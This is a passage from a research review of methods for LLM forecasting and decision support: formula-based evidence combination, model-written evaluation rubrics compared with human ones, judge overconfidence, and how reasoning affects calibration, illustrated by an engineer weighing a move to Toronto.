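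If two chains point the same way and share too many links, CHAIN keeps only the stronger one. It then combines the chains on each side as if any one of them could be enough:

$$p = 1 - \prod_{\pi}\bigl(1 - \Phi(\pi)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(\pi)$ is the score of chain $\pi$. Suppose two chains suggest that the Toronto office will expand, each with a score of 0.5, and none suggests the opposite. Together they score 0.75, which CHAIN converts into a probability of 88%. If the second chain mostly repeats the first, removing it brings the probability down to 75%.

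CHAIN makes its forecast by averaging the formula's result with the model's own estimate, and it gives the formula more weight when there are many strong chains on both sides.

Across four sets of forecasting questions, all three models had a lower average ECE with CHAIN than with a direct prompt. It fell from 19.7% to 10.2% for GPT-4o-mini, from 18.7% to 9.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 16.3% to 10.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Brier scores and accuracy improved too. However, the direct forecasts were easy to beat. GPT-4o-mini's average Brier score with the direct prompt was 0.269, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time. All three models are also old now.

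More evidence without this structure did not reliably improve calibration. The study tested six other methods that retrieve text for the model. All six had a higher average ECE than the direct prompt with GPT-4o-mini, but a slightly lower one with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Liu and colleagues prove that removing an overlapping chain can't raise the score for the side it supports. This follows from the formula whether or not the chain was redundant, so it doesn't show that removing the chain improves forecasts. In an ablation with DeepSeek-V3 on eight sets of questions, taking out the whole stage that removes duplicates and combines the chains raised the average ECE from 8.1% to 10.4%. That test doesn't separate the effect of removing duplicates from that of the formula, so LEAP's ablation is better evidence on duplicates.

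### When the model's own update is better

LEAP's baseline read all the documents at once. A model that takes notes as it searches is a stronger baseline, and Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that it outperformed a formula.

Murphy's forecaster searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step, the model rewrites a structured note containing its current probability, its confidence, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. The model writes each new probability directly, without a rule for calculating it from the evidence.

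Murphy first tested whether the notes helped by comparing the forecaster, on 400 question-and-date pairs from ForecastBench, with a version that searched the same way but kept no notes. Scores are on an index derived from the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 100, with 100 the best. Notes raised the overall score by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.4, which is small enough to be chance. Most of the gain came on questions from prediction markets. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's index scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.045 without notes and 0.025 with them.

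So a structured summary can help some models that still decide freely. Murphy doesn't know why GPT-5.4 was different. The notes may also have led to better searches, a benefit that wouldn't apply to the engineer's model because it doesn't search.

The second test bears more directly on formulas. Murphy replayed the same sequences of search results for 80 questions and replaced the model's own updates with Bayes' rule. To estimate the strength of each result, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the answer were yes, and separately if it were no. The ratio of the two ratings, after adding 0.5 to each to avoid zeros, multiplied the odds. A further setting, $\alpha$, reduced the weight of all the evidence to allow for overlap:

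$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \alpha \sum_t \log\frac{r_t(\text{yes}) + 0.5}{r_t(\text{no}) + 0.5}$$

Murphy chose the best value of $\alpha$ for each version on the same 80 questions, which makes the formula look better than it is. The Brier scores are converted from Murphy's index.

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability, no evidence | 0.136 | 0.117 |
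| Formula, each search result judged alone | 0.136 | 0.114 |
| Formula, summarised results judged in the light of earlier ones | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| The model's own updates | 0.088 | 0.083 |

Judging each result alone, as LEAP does, barely helped. The best $\alpha$ for that version was 0.05, so the formula worked best when it gave the evidence almost no weight. Summarising the results and showing the model what it had already learned helped, but the model's own updates were still clearly more accurate. The differences in ECE were smaller, which suggests that the model's main advantage was in discrimination.

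One of Murphy's examples shows what a formula can leave out. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, the model stayed at 65% for several steps and then submitted 28%, without any new search result. It had combined two pieces of information it already had, that the site's maps appeared to be old static images and that someone had to edit such images by hand. The name did not appear in time. The other four runs did not make this connection, and the average forecast was 57%.

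A system that judges each document in isolation can't combine two clues that mean little separately. The example also shows that a large change in confidence can be justified even without new information, as it might be when the engineer's model goes from 70% to 90%. But nothing in the forecaster would have prevented an equally large change in the wrong direction.

The two studies differ in enough ways to explain their opposite results. Chen and colleagues removed duplicate sources before combining the evidence, while Murphy applied one discount to all of it. A document in LEAP is a single item, while a search result in Murphy's test was a block of text averaging about 7,600 characters, often from several pages. Murphy's search results also came from a forecaster that chose each new search based on its own notes, which may have favoured that forecaster's way of updating. Nobody seems to have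 compared LEAP with a note-taking model on the same questions.

Murphy's results on priors are also milder than LEAP's. Giving the forecaster the market price helped substantially on questions from prediction markets. Giving it the base rate made a negligible difference on questions about data such as share prices and economic statistics, because it could look up better information. A prior seems to matter most when there is little other evidence. The engineer's model has no search results or market price, so it needs a good base rate more than these forecasters do, and may have more trouble finding one.

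Formulas did better in Murphy's study at a different task, combining complete forecasts. In preliminary tests, a plain average of several runs beat having a model read the reasoning from those runs and settle on a final answer, as the AIA Forecaster does.

### Factors the model writes itself

In all three of these systems the evidence comes from outside the model. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, come closer to the engineer's situation, because the model writes the factors. Take the question of whether a city should build a charging station at a given site. BIRD proceeds in this order:

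- The model describes ten situations that would favour each answer and condenses them into factors with possible values, such as heavy or light traffic. It does this from the general question, before it sees the details of any site.
- The model rates up to 128 random combinations of these values on a seven-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the researchers convert into percentages.
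- An algorithm finds the probability for each separate value that best reproduces the ratings when a fixed formula combines them.
- The model reads the details of a particular site and decides which values they imply. BIRD averages over the possible values of any factor that the details don't mention.

If $p_j$ is the probability of a "yes" given factor $j$ alone, the formula is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1 - p_j)}$$

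BIRD's formula starts from even odds and treats the factors as independent, so on its own it would double-count factors that overlap. Fitting each factor's probability to the model's ratings of whole combinations can reduce this, but only if the model accounted for the overlap in those ratings. Suppose the model rates a job with higher pay, faster saving and an earlier house purchase as "likely", which BIRD counts as 80%. The three factors then need only about 61% each to reproduce that rating.

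Writing the factors before seeing the details is also a sensible precaution, like the early commitment to a standard in Ebersole's study.

BIRD's headline result is that its probabilities agree with human judgements 30% better than those a model gives directly. Annotators saw two details that favoured the same answer and decided which favoured it more, or whether they were equal. The score is based on whether the probabilities for the two details fell in the same order. On 350 such pairs, BIRD scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-4 reasoning step by step and 0.33 for random guessing.

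GPT-4 did much better, scoring 0.54, when it saw the two details together and only had to choose between them. Much of BIRD's lead therefore comes from models being bad at giving finely graded numbers one at a time.

Like the AUROC, a test of order can't detect overconfidence. The annotators' judgements are also opinions about which detail is more persuasive, not records of what happened.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether BIRD chose the right answer in three sets of questions with answer keys, on commonsense reasoning, planning and the order of events. With Llama 3.1, the comparison between BIRD and ordinary step-by-step reasoning was as follows:

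| Questions | Step-by-step reasoning | Factors, fixed strengths | Factors, fitted strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 72.6% | 65.5% | 74.3% |
| Planning | 71.5% | 65.7% | 73.0% |
| Common sense | 90.8% | 86.7% | 92.3% |

The middle column is the version closest to a quick scorecard. The model generated the factors and labeled which answer each value supported, and the formula counted every supporting value as 75%. On all three sets, this was less accurate than letting the model reason freely. Fitting the strengths instead of fixing them at 75% made the method more accurate than free reasoning, but by less than two points. With the older Llama 2, even the fitted version was less accurate than step-by-step reasoning on two of the three sets.

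These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the resulting probabilities were calibrated. But they are a reason to doubt that adding up self-written factors by formula is enough. The result depends on the quality of the numbers put into the formula, and the engineer's model supplies only a first estimate for each factor.

### From probabilities to a choice

The last step is to turn probabilities into a decision, which also depends on how good each outcome would be. The engineer might prefer a 40% chance of a very good outcome to a certain, moderately good one. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses decision theory for this step, in four stages.

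First, the model lists unknown factors that could affect the user's goal, such as the weather or demand, and a few possible values for each. One value from every factor makes up a "state" of the world. Second, it rates how likely each value is in words, which a fixed table converts into probabilities. Third, it ranks combinations of a state and an action by how well they serve the goal, and a statistical model turns many such rankings into a numerical utility for each combination. Finally, ordinary arithmetic gives the expected utility of each action $a$,

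$$U(a) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

and DeLLMa recommends the action with the highest total. In practice it averages over a sample of states, because there are too many to list.

For the engineer, suppose the only unknown is whether the partner finds work in Toronto, which has a 30% chance. Toronto is worth 90 if the partner finds work and 40 if not, while Lisbon is worth 60 either way. Toronto's expected utility is $0.3 \times 90 + 0.7 \times 40 = 55$, so the recommendation is to stay in Lisbon. If the chance were above 40%, the recommendation would be to go. Unlike a weighted scorecard, this calculation shows the engineer which fact is worth checking. But the gap between 60 and 55 is not a probability that staying is the right choice, and neither is a scorecard's lead in points.

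The researchers tested DeLLMa on two kinds of choice. In one, a farmer chose a fruit to plant, and the right answer was the fruit with the highest price times yield the following year. In the other, an investor chose one stock to hold for December 2023. The model listed the unknowns itself, but the prompts gave it outside information in the form of agricultural reports or past share prices.

In its best setting, DeLLMa with GPT-4 chose correctly in 73% of the farming problems and 64% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 33% and 35% right with a direct prompt. In the farming problems, DeLLMa also did better than a method similar to criteria-then-decide prompting, in which the model listed the unknown factors, judged how likely they were and then made its own decision. But DeLLMa also used many more requests to the model, so the formula may not explain all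 of the improvement.

The 120 problems in each set are less evidence than they appear to be, because they are all the possible groups of two or more from the same seven fruits or seven stocks. The fruit that did best that year is the right answer in 63 of the 120, so a method that happened to favour it would get more than half of the problems right from one good guess.

DeLLMa measures calibration, but only for the forecasts of the unknown factors in the farming problems. Their ECE was 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.064 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.142 for Claude 3. These are respectable figures, but the forecasts had little influence on the choices made with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Replacing them with equal probabilities for every value lowered accuracy only from 60.0% to 58.3% with GPT-4 and from 47.5% to 45.8% with Gemini 1.5. With Claude 3, accuracy fell more, from 40.8% to 32.5%.

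For two of the three models, then, most of DeLLMa's success came from ranking the outcomes. The rankings matched the researchers' own in 65% to 70% of pairs when the only goal was to make as much money as possible. The engineer's model would have to rank a better career with an unemployed partner against a duller job near family, and the engineer hasn't told it how to compare them.

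## Are the criteria that a model writes good enough to decide by?

A formula can't make up for a consideration that is missing from the list. The engineer's model listed pay, career prospects, the partner's job, distance from family and ease of return before it scored either city, so the scorecard could compare the cities only on those five. When researchers compare model-written criteria with human ones, they usually find that models are much better at applying criteria than at choosing them.

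A model-written rubric is often a list of yes-or-no requirements for a good answer to a request. The model checks each candidate answer against the list and prefers the one that meets more requirements. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The model's rubric tested whether the arithmetic was valid, so the model preferred an answer that assumed 3% interest, which nothing in the question supported, and calculated a precise total. The human rubric required an answer to ask for the missing interest rate. A single deposit of 120,000 compounded yearly for 30 years grows to about 291,000 at 3%, but to about 689,000 at 6%.

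In most tests of model-written rubrics, as in this one, a judge compares two written answers, and researchers check its choice against a human preference or an answer key. A model comparing two courses of action also has to work out what matters, including things the user didn't mention, and then weigh the results. But the engineer's life in Toronto hasn't happened yet, so scoring it is partly a forecast, whereas a judge can check a written answer directly. A request for a written answer also says roughly what a good one should contain, while the engineer's question doesn't say how much being near family is worth. Both differences suggest that comparing the engineer's options is harder than judging written answers.

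### No rubric, its own rubric, a human's rubric

Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 hard comparisons from existing sets of human preferences, covering general chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Two annotators wrote criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged their lists into a rubric, usually of four to six items. They worked without seeing the answers so that they couldn't shift the criteria to suit a favourite. Seven models then judged the pairs under three conditions.

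| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge did better with its own rubric than with none, but the five strongest gained only 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points.

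Without a rubric, two judges scored below chance. They could do so because the researchers chose pairs that would mislead a judge. In many of them, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, or has neater formatting or a more confident tone. A judge that favours long answers will repeatedly get such pairs wrong. The researchers also kept pairs on which a group of judge models had made several reasoning errors. This selection makes judging without a rubric look less accurate than it is on ordinary pairs, and almost anything that draws attention away from length and polish will look like an improvement.

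The human rubrics also gave the judges information about what a person thinks is important, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. The judges' own rubrics couldn't supply this. The jump to about 85% therefore shows that models can use good criteria once they have them. Because the human rubrics added information as well as structure, the 25-point gain can't be attributed to structure alone.

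Safety cases fared worst. The three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried on Gemini-3-Flash got between 25% and 29% of safety pairs right with rubrics the model wrote itself, compared with about 90% with human rubrics. The human rubrics included criteria for when an answer should refuse. The models seldom proposed such a criterion, and without one a refusal looks like an answer that fails to help. The gap is far too large to be chance, even with only about 80 safety pairs. Something similar could happen to the engineer. The best reply might be to ask whether the partner is willing to move before recommending anything, but a scorecard with two columns, Toronto and Lisbon, has no place for that question.

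More computation didn't fix the criteria. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per request instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed around 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics made almost no difference. Adding more human criteria did help, raising Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy from 75.4% with two items to 85.3% with eight, so the value of a longer list depends on what the extra items are.

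To see what was wrong with the items, the researchers compared the output of five rubric-writing methods with the human rubrics. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they wrote matched nothing on the human list. The paper calls these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which seems too harsh, since a sensible criterion can be missing from a list of five. But the models also wrote more unnecessary items than people did, 17.9% against 10.1%, and more extremely rigid ones. One user wanted Java code to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned, and left out the fact that the request was impossible.

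### When a rubric makes the judge worse

Shen and colleagues found that a model's own criteria can make its judgments much worse. They tested two judges on 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They also used PPE, a collection of 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Judge and test | No rubric | Criteria from the request alone | Criteria after seeing sample answers |
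|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |

Judges did 10 to 16 points worse in all four cases when they used criteria written from the request alone. When the model read eight sample answers before writing the criteria, the judges regained most of those points, but they did better than with no rubric in only one case.

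The choice of pairs probably explains much of why the same idea helped in one benchmark and harmed in another. RubricBench took some of its pairs from PPE but kept only the hard ones. On the full PPE collection, an overall impression was right two thirds of the time, so replacing it with a rubric could lower accuracy much more than on the hard pairs.

The judges also used the criteria differently. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the judge answered yes or no to each criterion separately, and a weighted sum decided the winner. The instructions forbade the judge to use outside knowledge and the rubric writer to give away the answer. These restrictions are a serious handicap when a question has a right answer. For a multiple-choice question about evidence law, one first-draft criterion was "Correctly considers the legal elements required to prove malicious prosecution". A judge that can't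 draw on its knowledge of law can't tell whether an answer meets this criterion, and none of the six draft criteria named the right option. Two answers can also meet the same criteria and tie. If ties counted as errors, that would help explain why accuracy fell below 50%.

In RubricBench, the judge was given the rubric but made the final choice itself, so it could draw on its own knowledge or be inconsistent. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. Such lapses are one reason accuracy reached only about 85% even with human rubrics.

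The subject matters as well. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ran GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark and found that its own rubric slightly lowered its overall accuracy, from 61.1% to 60.3%. Set beside Zhang and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek-v3.2, the results by subject look like this:

| Subject | DeepSeek, no rubric | DeepSeek, own rubric | DeepSeek, human rubric | GPT-5.4, no rubric | GPT-5.4, own rubric |
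|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 26.5% | 61.3% | 79.7% | 53.1% | 55.9% |
| Instruction following | 32.3% | 62.9% | 71.0% | 66.1% | 71.0% |
| Coding | 46.9% | 58.7% | 92.6% | 64.9% | 60.1% |
| Science | 56.0% | 55.6% | 89.2% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 33.8% | 31.3% | 95.0% | 56.3% | 51.2% |

Self-written criteria helped both models with chat and with following instructions, where a checklist can remind the judge of what the user asked for. They made no difference for DeepSeek in science, and they made GPT-5.4 worse at science, coding and safety, though GPT-OSS-120B did improve in science with its own rubric. Still, it makes sense that a checklist is most useful when the request already states the criteria, and the engineer's request states very few.

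Shen and colleagues then developed a method that raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%. It splits any criterion that too many sample answers satisfy, discards duplicates and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong one's, and gives overlapping criteria less weight. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro's sample answers to GPT-4o's own accounted for 11 points of the gain. With only its own samples, GPT-4o scored 62.3%, which is 6.7 points better than with no rubric, although with 350 pairs some of that difference could be luck.

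The method also didn't transfer well. When Sun and colleagues reproduced it on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 57.6%, while rubrics the model wrote in the ordinary way scored 59.0%.

The engineer could create the equivalent of sample answers by having the model write several full recommendations, some for Toronto and some for Lisbon, and then asking which considerations separate the convincing ones from the rest. This might produce sharper criteria than a list written without examples. But it would lose the protection of settling the criteria before seeing the options, and the human annotators, at least, wrote criteria that worked without seeing any answers.

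### A different list each time

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that Siro and colleagues (2026) found that a model writes similar rubrics each time, but different models write different ones. Someone who asks the same chatbot twice may therefore take the repeated answer as confirmation, when another company's chatbot would have judged the options by different standards.

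Even rubrics written by the same system can look alike but produce different scores. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had an AI agent write three separate rubrics for each programming task. The three sets averaged 10.4 or 10.5 criteria per rubric and gave each category nearly the same share of the weight. But the score for a given piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as it did when the code was judged repeatedly with one rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020).

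If the engineer's model scored the two cities five times with the same criteria and Toronto won every time, that agreement would not reflect the larger source of variation, which is the choice of criteria.

The three sets of coding rubrics were nearly equal in quality on average, with an AUROC for separating good code from bad of 0.842 for two sets and 0.818 for the third. A company that screens thousands of programs could use any of them and get similar overall results. That doesn't help the engineer, who has one decision to make, if the verdict depends on which rubric the model happened to write.

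A large model's criteria don't reliably match an expert's either. *GenRubric* (2026) compared rankings of answers to 700 questions in healthcare, finance, law and research. Rankings based on rubrics from Qwen3.5-397B, a large general-purpose model, correlated only weakly with those based on expert rubrics (rank correlation 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation).

### Closing the gap with outside help

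Three methods have brought model-written criteria closer to human ones, and all of them give the model something beyond the request.

Sun and colleagues' method, Support Vector Rubrics, learns from about 36,600 pairs of answers with known human preferences. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that would tell the preferred answer from the rejected one, and these go into a shared bank. A small network then learns which criteria suit which kind of request and how much weight to give each, so that preferred answers score higher by a clear margin. Next, the method finds pairs that it still gets wrong or only just gets right, and a model writes plausible but inferior answers to make the test harder. The method adds criteria to handle these cases. After three rounds the bank is fixed. For a new request, the system picks six criteria before it sees any answer.

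With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this system scored 82.8% on RubricBench, close to the 83.1% the same judge reached with human rubrics. It still trailed human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%. The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also a source for RubricBench. The researchers removed examples with overlapping text, but the system may still have learned the preferences of the same group of raters. The result nonetheless shows that a model can express nearly all of the useful criteria in words. The model lacked information about which criteria people care about when it wrote a rubric unaided, and 36,600 human choices supplied it. No comparable record exists of people who chose between jobs like the engineer's and later reported whether they were glad of their choice.

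A lighter method is to show the model rubrics that experts wrote for similar questions. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) did this in *RubricRAG* with Qwen3-14B, using health questions and rubrics written by physicians. Scores from the rubrics the model wrote unaided had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from the physicians' rubrics. The correlation rose to 0.47 with twenty randomly chosen examples and to 0.55 with examples from similar questions.

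One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, who asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians' criteria included getting the staff to arrange transport, recognising particular warning signs, and not suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself. The unaided rubric was more general, and five of its ten criteria had a mistake that would be easy to miss: they subtracted points for doing the right thing, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment". If the rubric were applied literally, an answer that did everything right would earn 17 points and lose 17, for a total of zero.

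Faults like this may explain why the physicians' answers scored an average of −0.035 on the unaided rubrics but 0.366 on the physicians' rubrics. With the retrieved examples, the average rose to 0.408, but the model also repeated itself more. For example, it would write one criterion that rewarded recommending a transfer and another that penalised failing to recommend one, which counts the same concern twice.

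*Rubricon* tests its rubrics before using them. It drafts five, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, adds criteria for whatever the draft overlooks, and removes any that the weak model passes more often than the strong one. On four sets of professional, consumer and medical questions, its rankings of answers had an average correlation of 0.428 with those from expert rubrics, compared with 0.393 for the next best method. Choosing the best of five drafts raised the correlation only from 0.359 to 0.364. Most of the improvement came from writing deliberately flawed or incomplete answers and seeing what the rubric failed to catch. On two of the four sets, the system also received expert reasoning or expert answers.

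On RubricBench it reached only 59.8%, counting only the pairs on which the two scores clearly differed. The paper recommends that experts always review the generated rubrics.

The engineer could adapt the last two methods without any training data. Instead of the physicians' rubrics, they could paste in a checklist written by people who have moved abroad with a partner. They could also ask the model to describe a move that scores well on every criterion and still goes badly, which would expose gaps in the criteria. None of these studies tested either approach on a personal decision.

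### How sure should the judge be?

Once the criteria are fixed, strong models apply them well. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared models' verdicts on 2,458 single criteria with human labels. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on criteria that were met and on criteria that were not) was 91% for research reports and 89% for coding work. A judge that is 90% accurate on each criterion would get all five items on a list right only 59% of the time if its errors were independent, though an error on a minor item might not change the overall verdict. *RubricEval* (2026) found that widely used judges still struggled with hard cases, but did better when they reasoned explicitly and checked one criterion at a time.

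Some disagreement about whether an answer meets a criterion is unavoidable, even among experts. In *PRBench* (2025), pairs of experts checked answers to demanding professional questions against the same written criteria. Their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the three model judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. If specialists disagree this much about whether a written answer meets a written criterion, a model that is 95% sure that Toronto offers "good career prospects" is probably overconfident.

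Smaller judges may make little use of the answers they grade. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a simple classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without showing it any answers. On health questions it reached a balanced accuracy of between 80% and 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Part of this accuracy doesn't indicate a fault in the judges, because answers usually fail a demanding criterion, such as one requiring a specific correct dose, and the wording alone makes that predictable.

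The researchers therefore tested whether changing the evidence changed the verdict. In 493 cases they gave the judge one answer written to meet a criterion and another written to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 38% of cases, and did the reverse in 18%. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed as it should have in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, so some contrasts may have been flawed despite manual checks. GPT-5.4's results suggest that larger judges are much more responsive to such changes.

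Clinicians wrote these rubrics, so the problem isn't limited to criteria that models write. But a model that writes its own criteria also controls their wording. Almost any move abroad would fail "guarantees the partner a job" and pass "offers new professional experiences". The wording of a scorecard can therefore favor one city before the model has considered any facts about it.

Model judges are also overconfident when they apply criteria that someone else has written. In the grading experiments by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 86% of confidence scores were above 0.8, while average accuracy was between 70% and 78%. These scores included both token probabilities and the models' ratings of their own confidence from 1 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Confidence was even higher when measured by agreement between repeated samples. All five samples agreed in 89.5% of cases, which puts average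 agreement at about 97%.

High confidence was little use for picking out the reliable verdicts. A teacher who accepted only the grades in which the larger models stated the most confidence, and wanted at most 10% of those to be wrong, could accept 31% of the grades on one set of questions, 17% on another and 4% on the third. These figures are for verdicts on single criteria. A final recommendation also depends on whether the criteria were the right ones, and confidence in the individual scores doesn't cover that uncertainty.

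None of these experiments measured the same judge's calibration with and without a rubric it had written. A direct test would give the same judge the same pairs with no rubric, with its own rubric, and with another model's rubric, and ask for its confidence using the same wording each time. The other model's rubric is needed because a model may be more confident in judgments based on criteria it wrote itself.

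The accuracy figures limit how much extra confidence could be justified. Gemini-3-Pro was right on 57.3% of the RubricBench pairs without a rubric and 60.4% with its own. If, like the engineer's model, it had stated 70% confidence in every direct verdict and 90% in every verdict with a rubric, its Brier score would have worsened from 0.26 to 0.33, even though its choices had improved slightly. Of the seven judges, only DeepSeek-v3.2 gained close to 20 points in accuracy, and it started well below chance on pairs selected to mislead it.

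## Does longer reasoning make stated confidence more accurate?

With a scorecard, the model writes several hundred words before giving the engineer a recommendation. If its confidence then rises from 70% to 90%, the criteria may be responsible, or writing any text of that length may make the model more confident. To tell which, we would need a third answer in which the model reasons freely at the same length without listing criteria. Nobody seems to have run that comparison on advice, but researchers have tested how reasoning alone affects confidence, with conflicting results.

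Most of this work concerns reasoning models, which include many current chatbots. Even the engineer's "direct" 70% may therefore have come after reasoning that the engineer never saw.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

The most favourable results come from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two on general knowledge and four of harder multiple-choice problems. For each answer, it then chose one of ten confidence labels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%).

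The reasoning models reportedly did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The full tables suggest 32, because one reasoning model had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on a set of maths problems. All the main results for two of the six models are identical to three decimal places, so one set is probably a copy of the other. Neither slip changes the overall pattern.

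Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement in calibration. On the general-knowledge set TriviaQA, the ordinary model Qwen2.5 and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had similar accuracy, at 71.8% and 72.7%. But Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two confidence labels for more than 80% of its answers, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range. R1-Distill-Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5.

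*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the chance of being right for five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Like the AUROC, though, a correlation doesn't measure overconfidence.

The ordinary models in Yoon and colleagues' experiment also reasoned step by step, so the experiment compared two kinds of reasoning. When the researchers interrupted the models at regular intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence label, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they wrote. The ordinary models showed no such trend, so more text did not help by itself. On NonambigQA, the harder general-knowledge set, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before they had written anything.

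### What the reasoning has to contain

Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to find out which parts mattered, then asked the model again for an answer and a confidence label. The table gives the ECE for each version.

| Reasoning the model was given | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the passage assessing its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
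| Without hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Only the steps that support the final answer | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

With only the supporting steps left, the model was as accurate as before, but its calibration was about as poor as with no reasoning. The deleted material included other possible answers and changes of mind. Some of the effect may come from lost hedges, since the published example of a pruned text has none left, and removing hedges alone produced about half of the deterioration. The test covered only one model. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of scorecards whose criteria all support an answer the model already favours.

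Ordinary models can learn the more useful kind of reasoning from examples. When given three samples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, all three ordinary models tested were better calibrated on both general-knowledge sets. GLM-4's ECE, for example, fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA.

Simply asking for alternatives made calibration worse. Yoon and colleagues told four ordinary models to give four candidate answers with a confidence for each, then took the answer with the highest confidence. This raised the ECE in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.037. Picking the highest number probably favours answers whose confidence is too high.

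A different prompt split the reasoning into four steps and asked for confidence after each, which is a little closer to scoring criteria one by one. It lowered the ECE in seven of eight comparisons, but only by 0.019 on average, and the Brier score got worse in half of them. Neither structure helped nearly as much as the worked examples.

### The same two models, the opposite result

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also compared Qwen2.5 with R1-Distill-Qwen, which was trained on examples of a stronger model's reasoning, and with Skywork, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen given further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to practice problems. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE.

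| Questions | Qwen2.5 | R1-Distill-Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME) | 9.7%, 0.752 | 65.7%, 0.240 | 51.3%, 0.183 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 39.4%, 0.411 | 62.6%, 0.217 | 63.6%, 0.174 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 5.3%, 0.623 | 7.3%, 0.702 | 6.8%, 0.624 |
| Changing facts (FreshQA) | 35.2%, 0.438 | 36.3%, 0.483 | 36.2%, 0.442 |

Training on reasoning examples greatly improved calibration in maths and science, but made it worse on both sets of factual questions. Reinforcement learning then returned calibration on the factual questions to about its original level. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 on all six question sets in the study, including the factual ones, so the worse calibration on facts may be limited to smaller models.

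The maths result is less encouraging than it looks because calibration improved through higher accuracy, not lower confidence. If nearly all of the ECE reflects overconfidence, average confidence was about 85% for Qwen2.5 and about 90% for R1-Distill-Qwen. Accuracy rose by 56 points, which brought it close to average confidence. Writing criteria won't improve calibration in this way on the engineer's question unless it makes the recommendation much more accurate.

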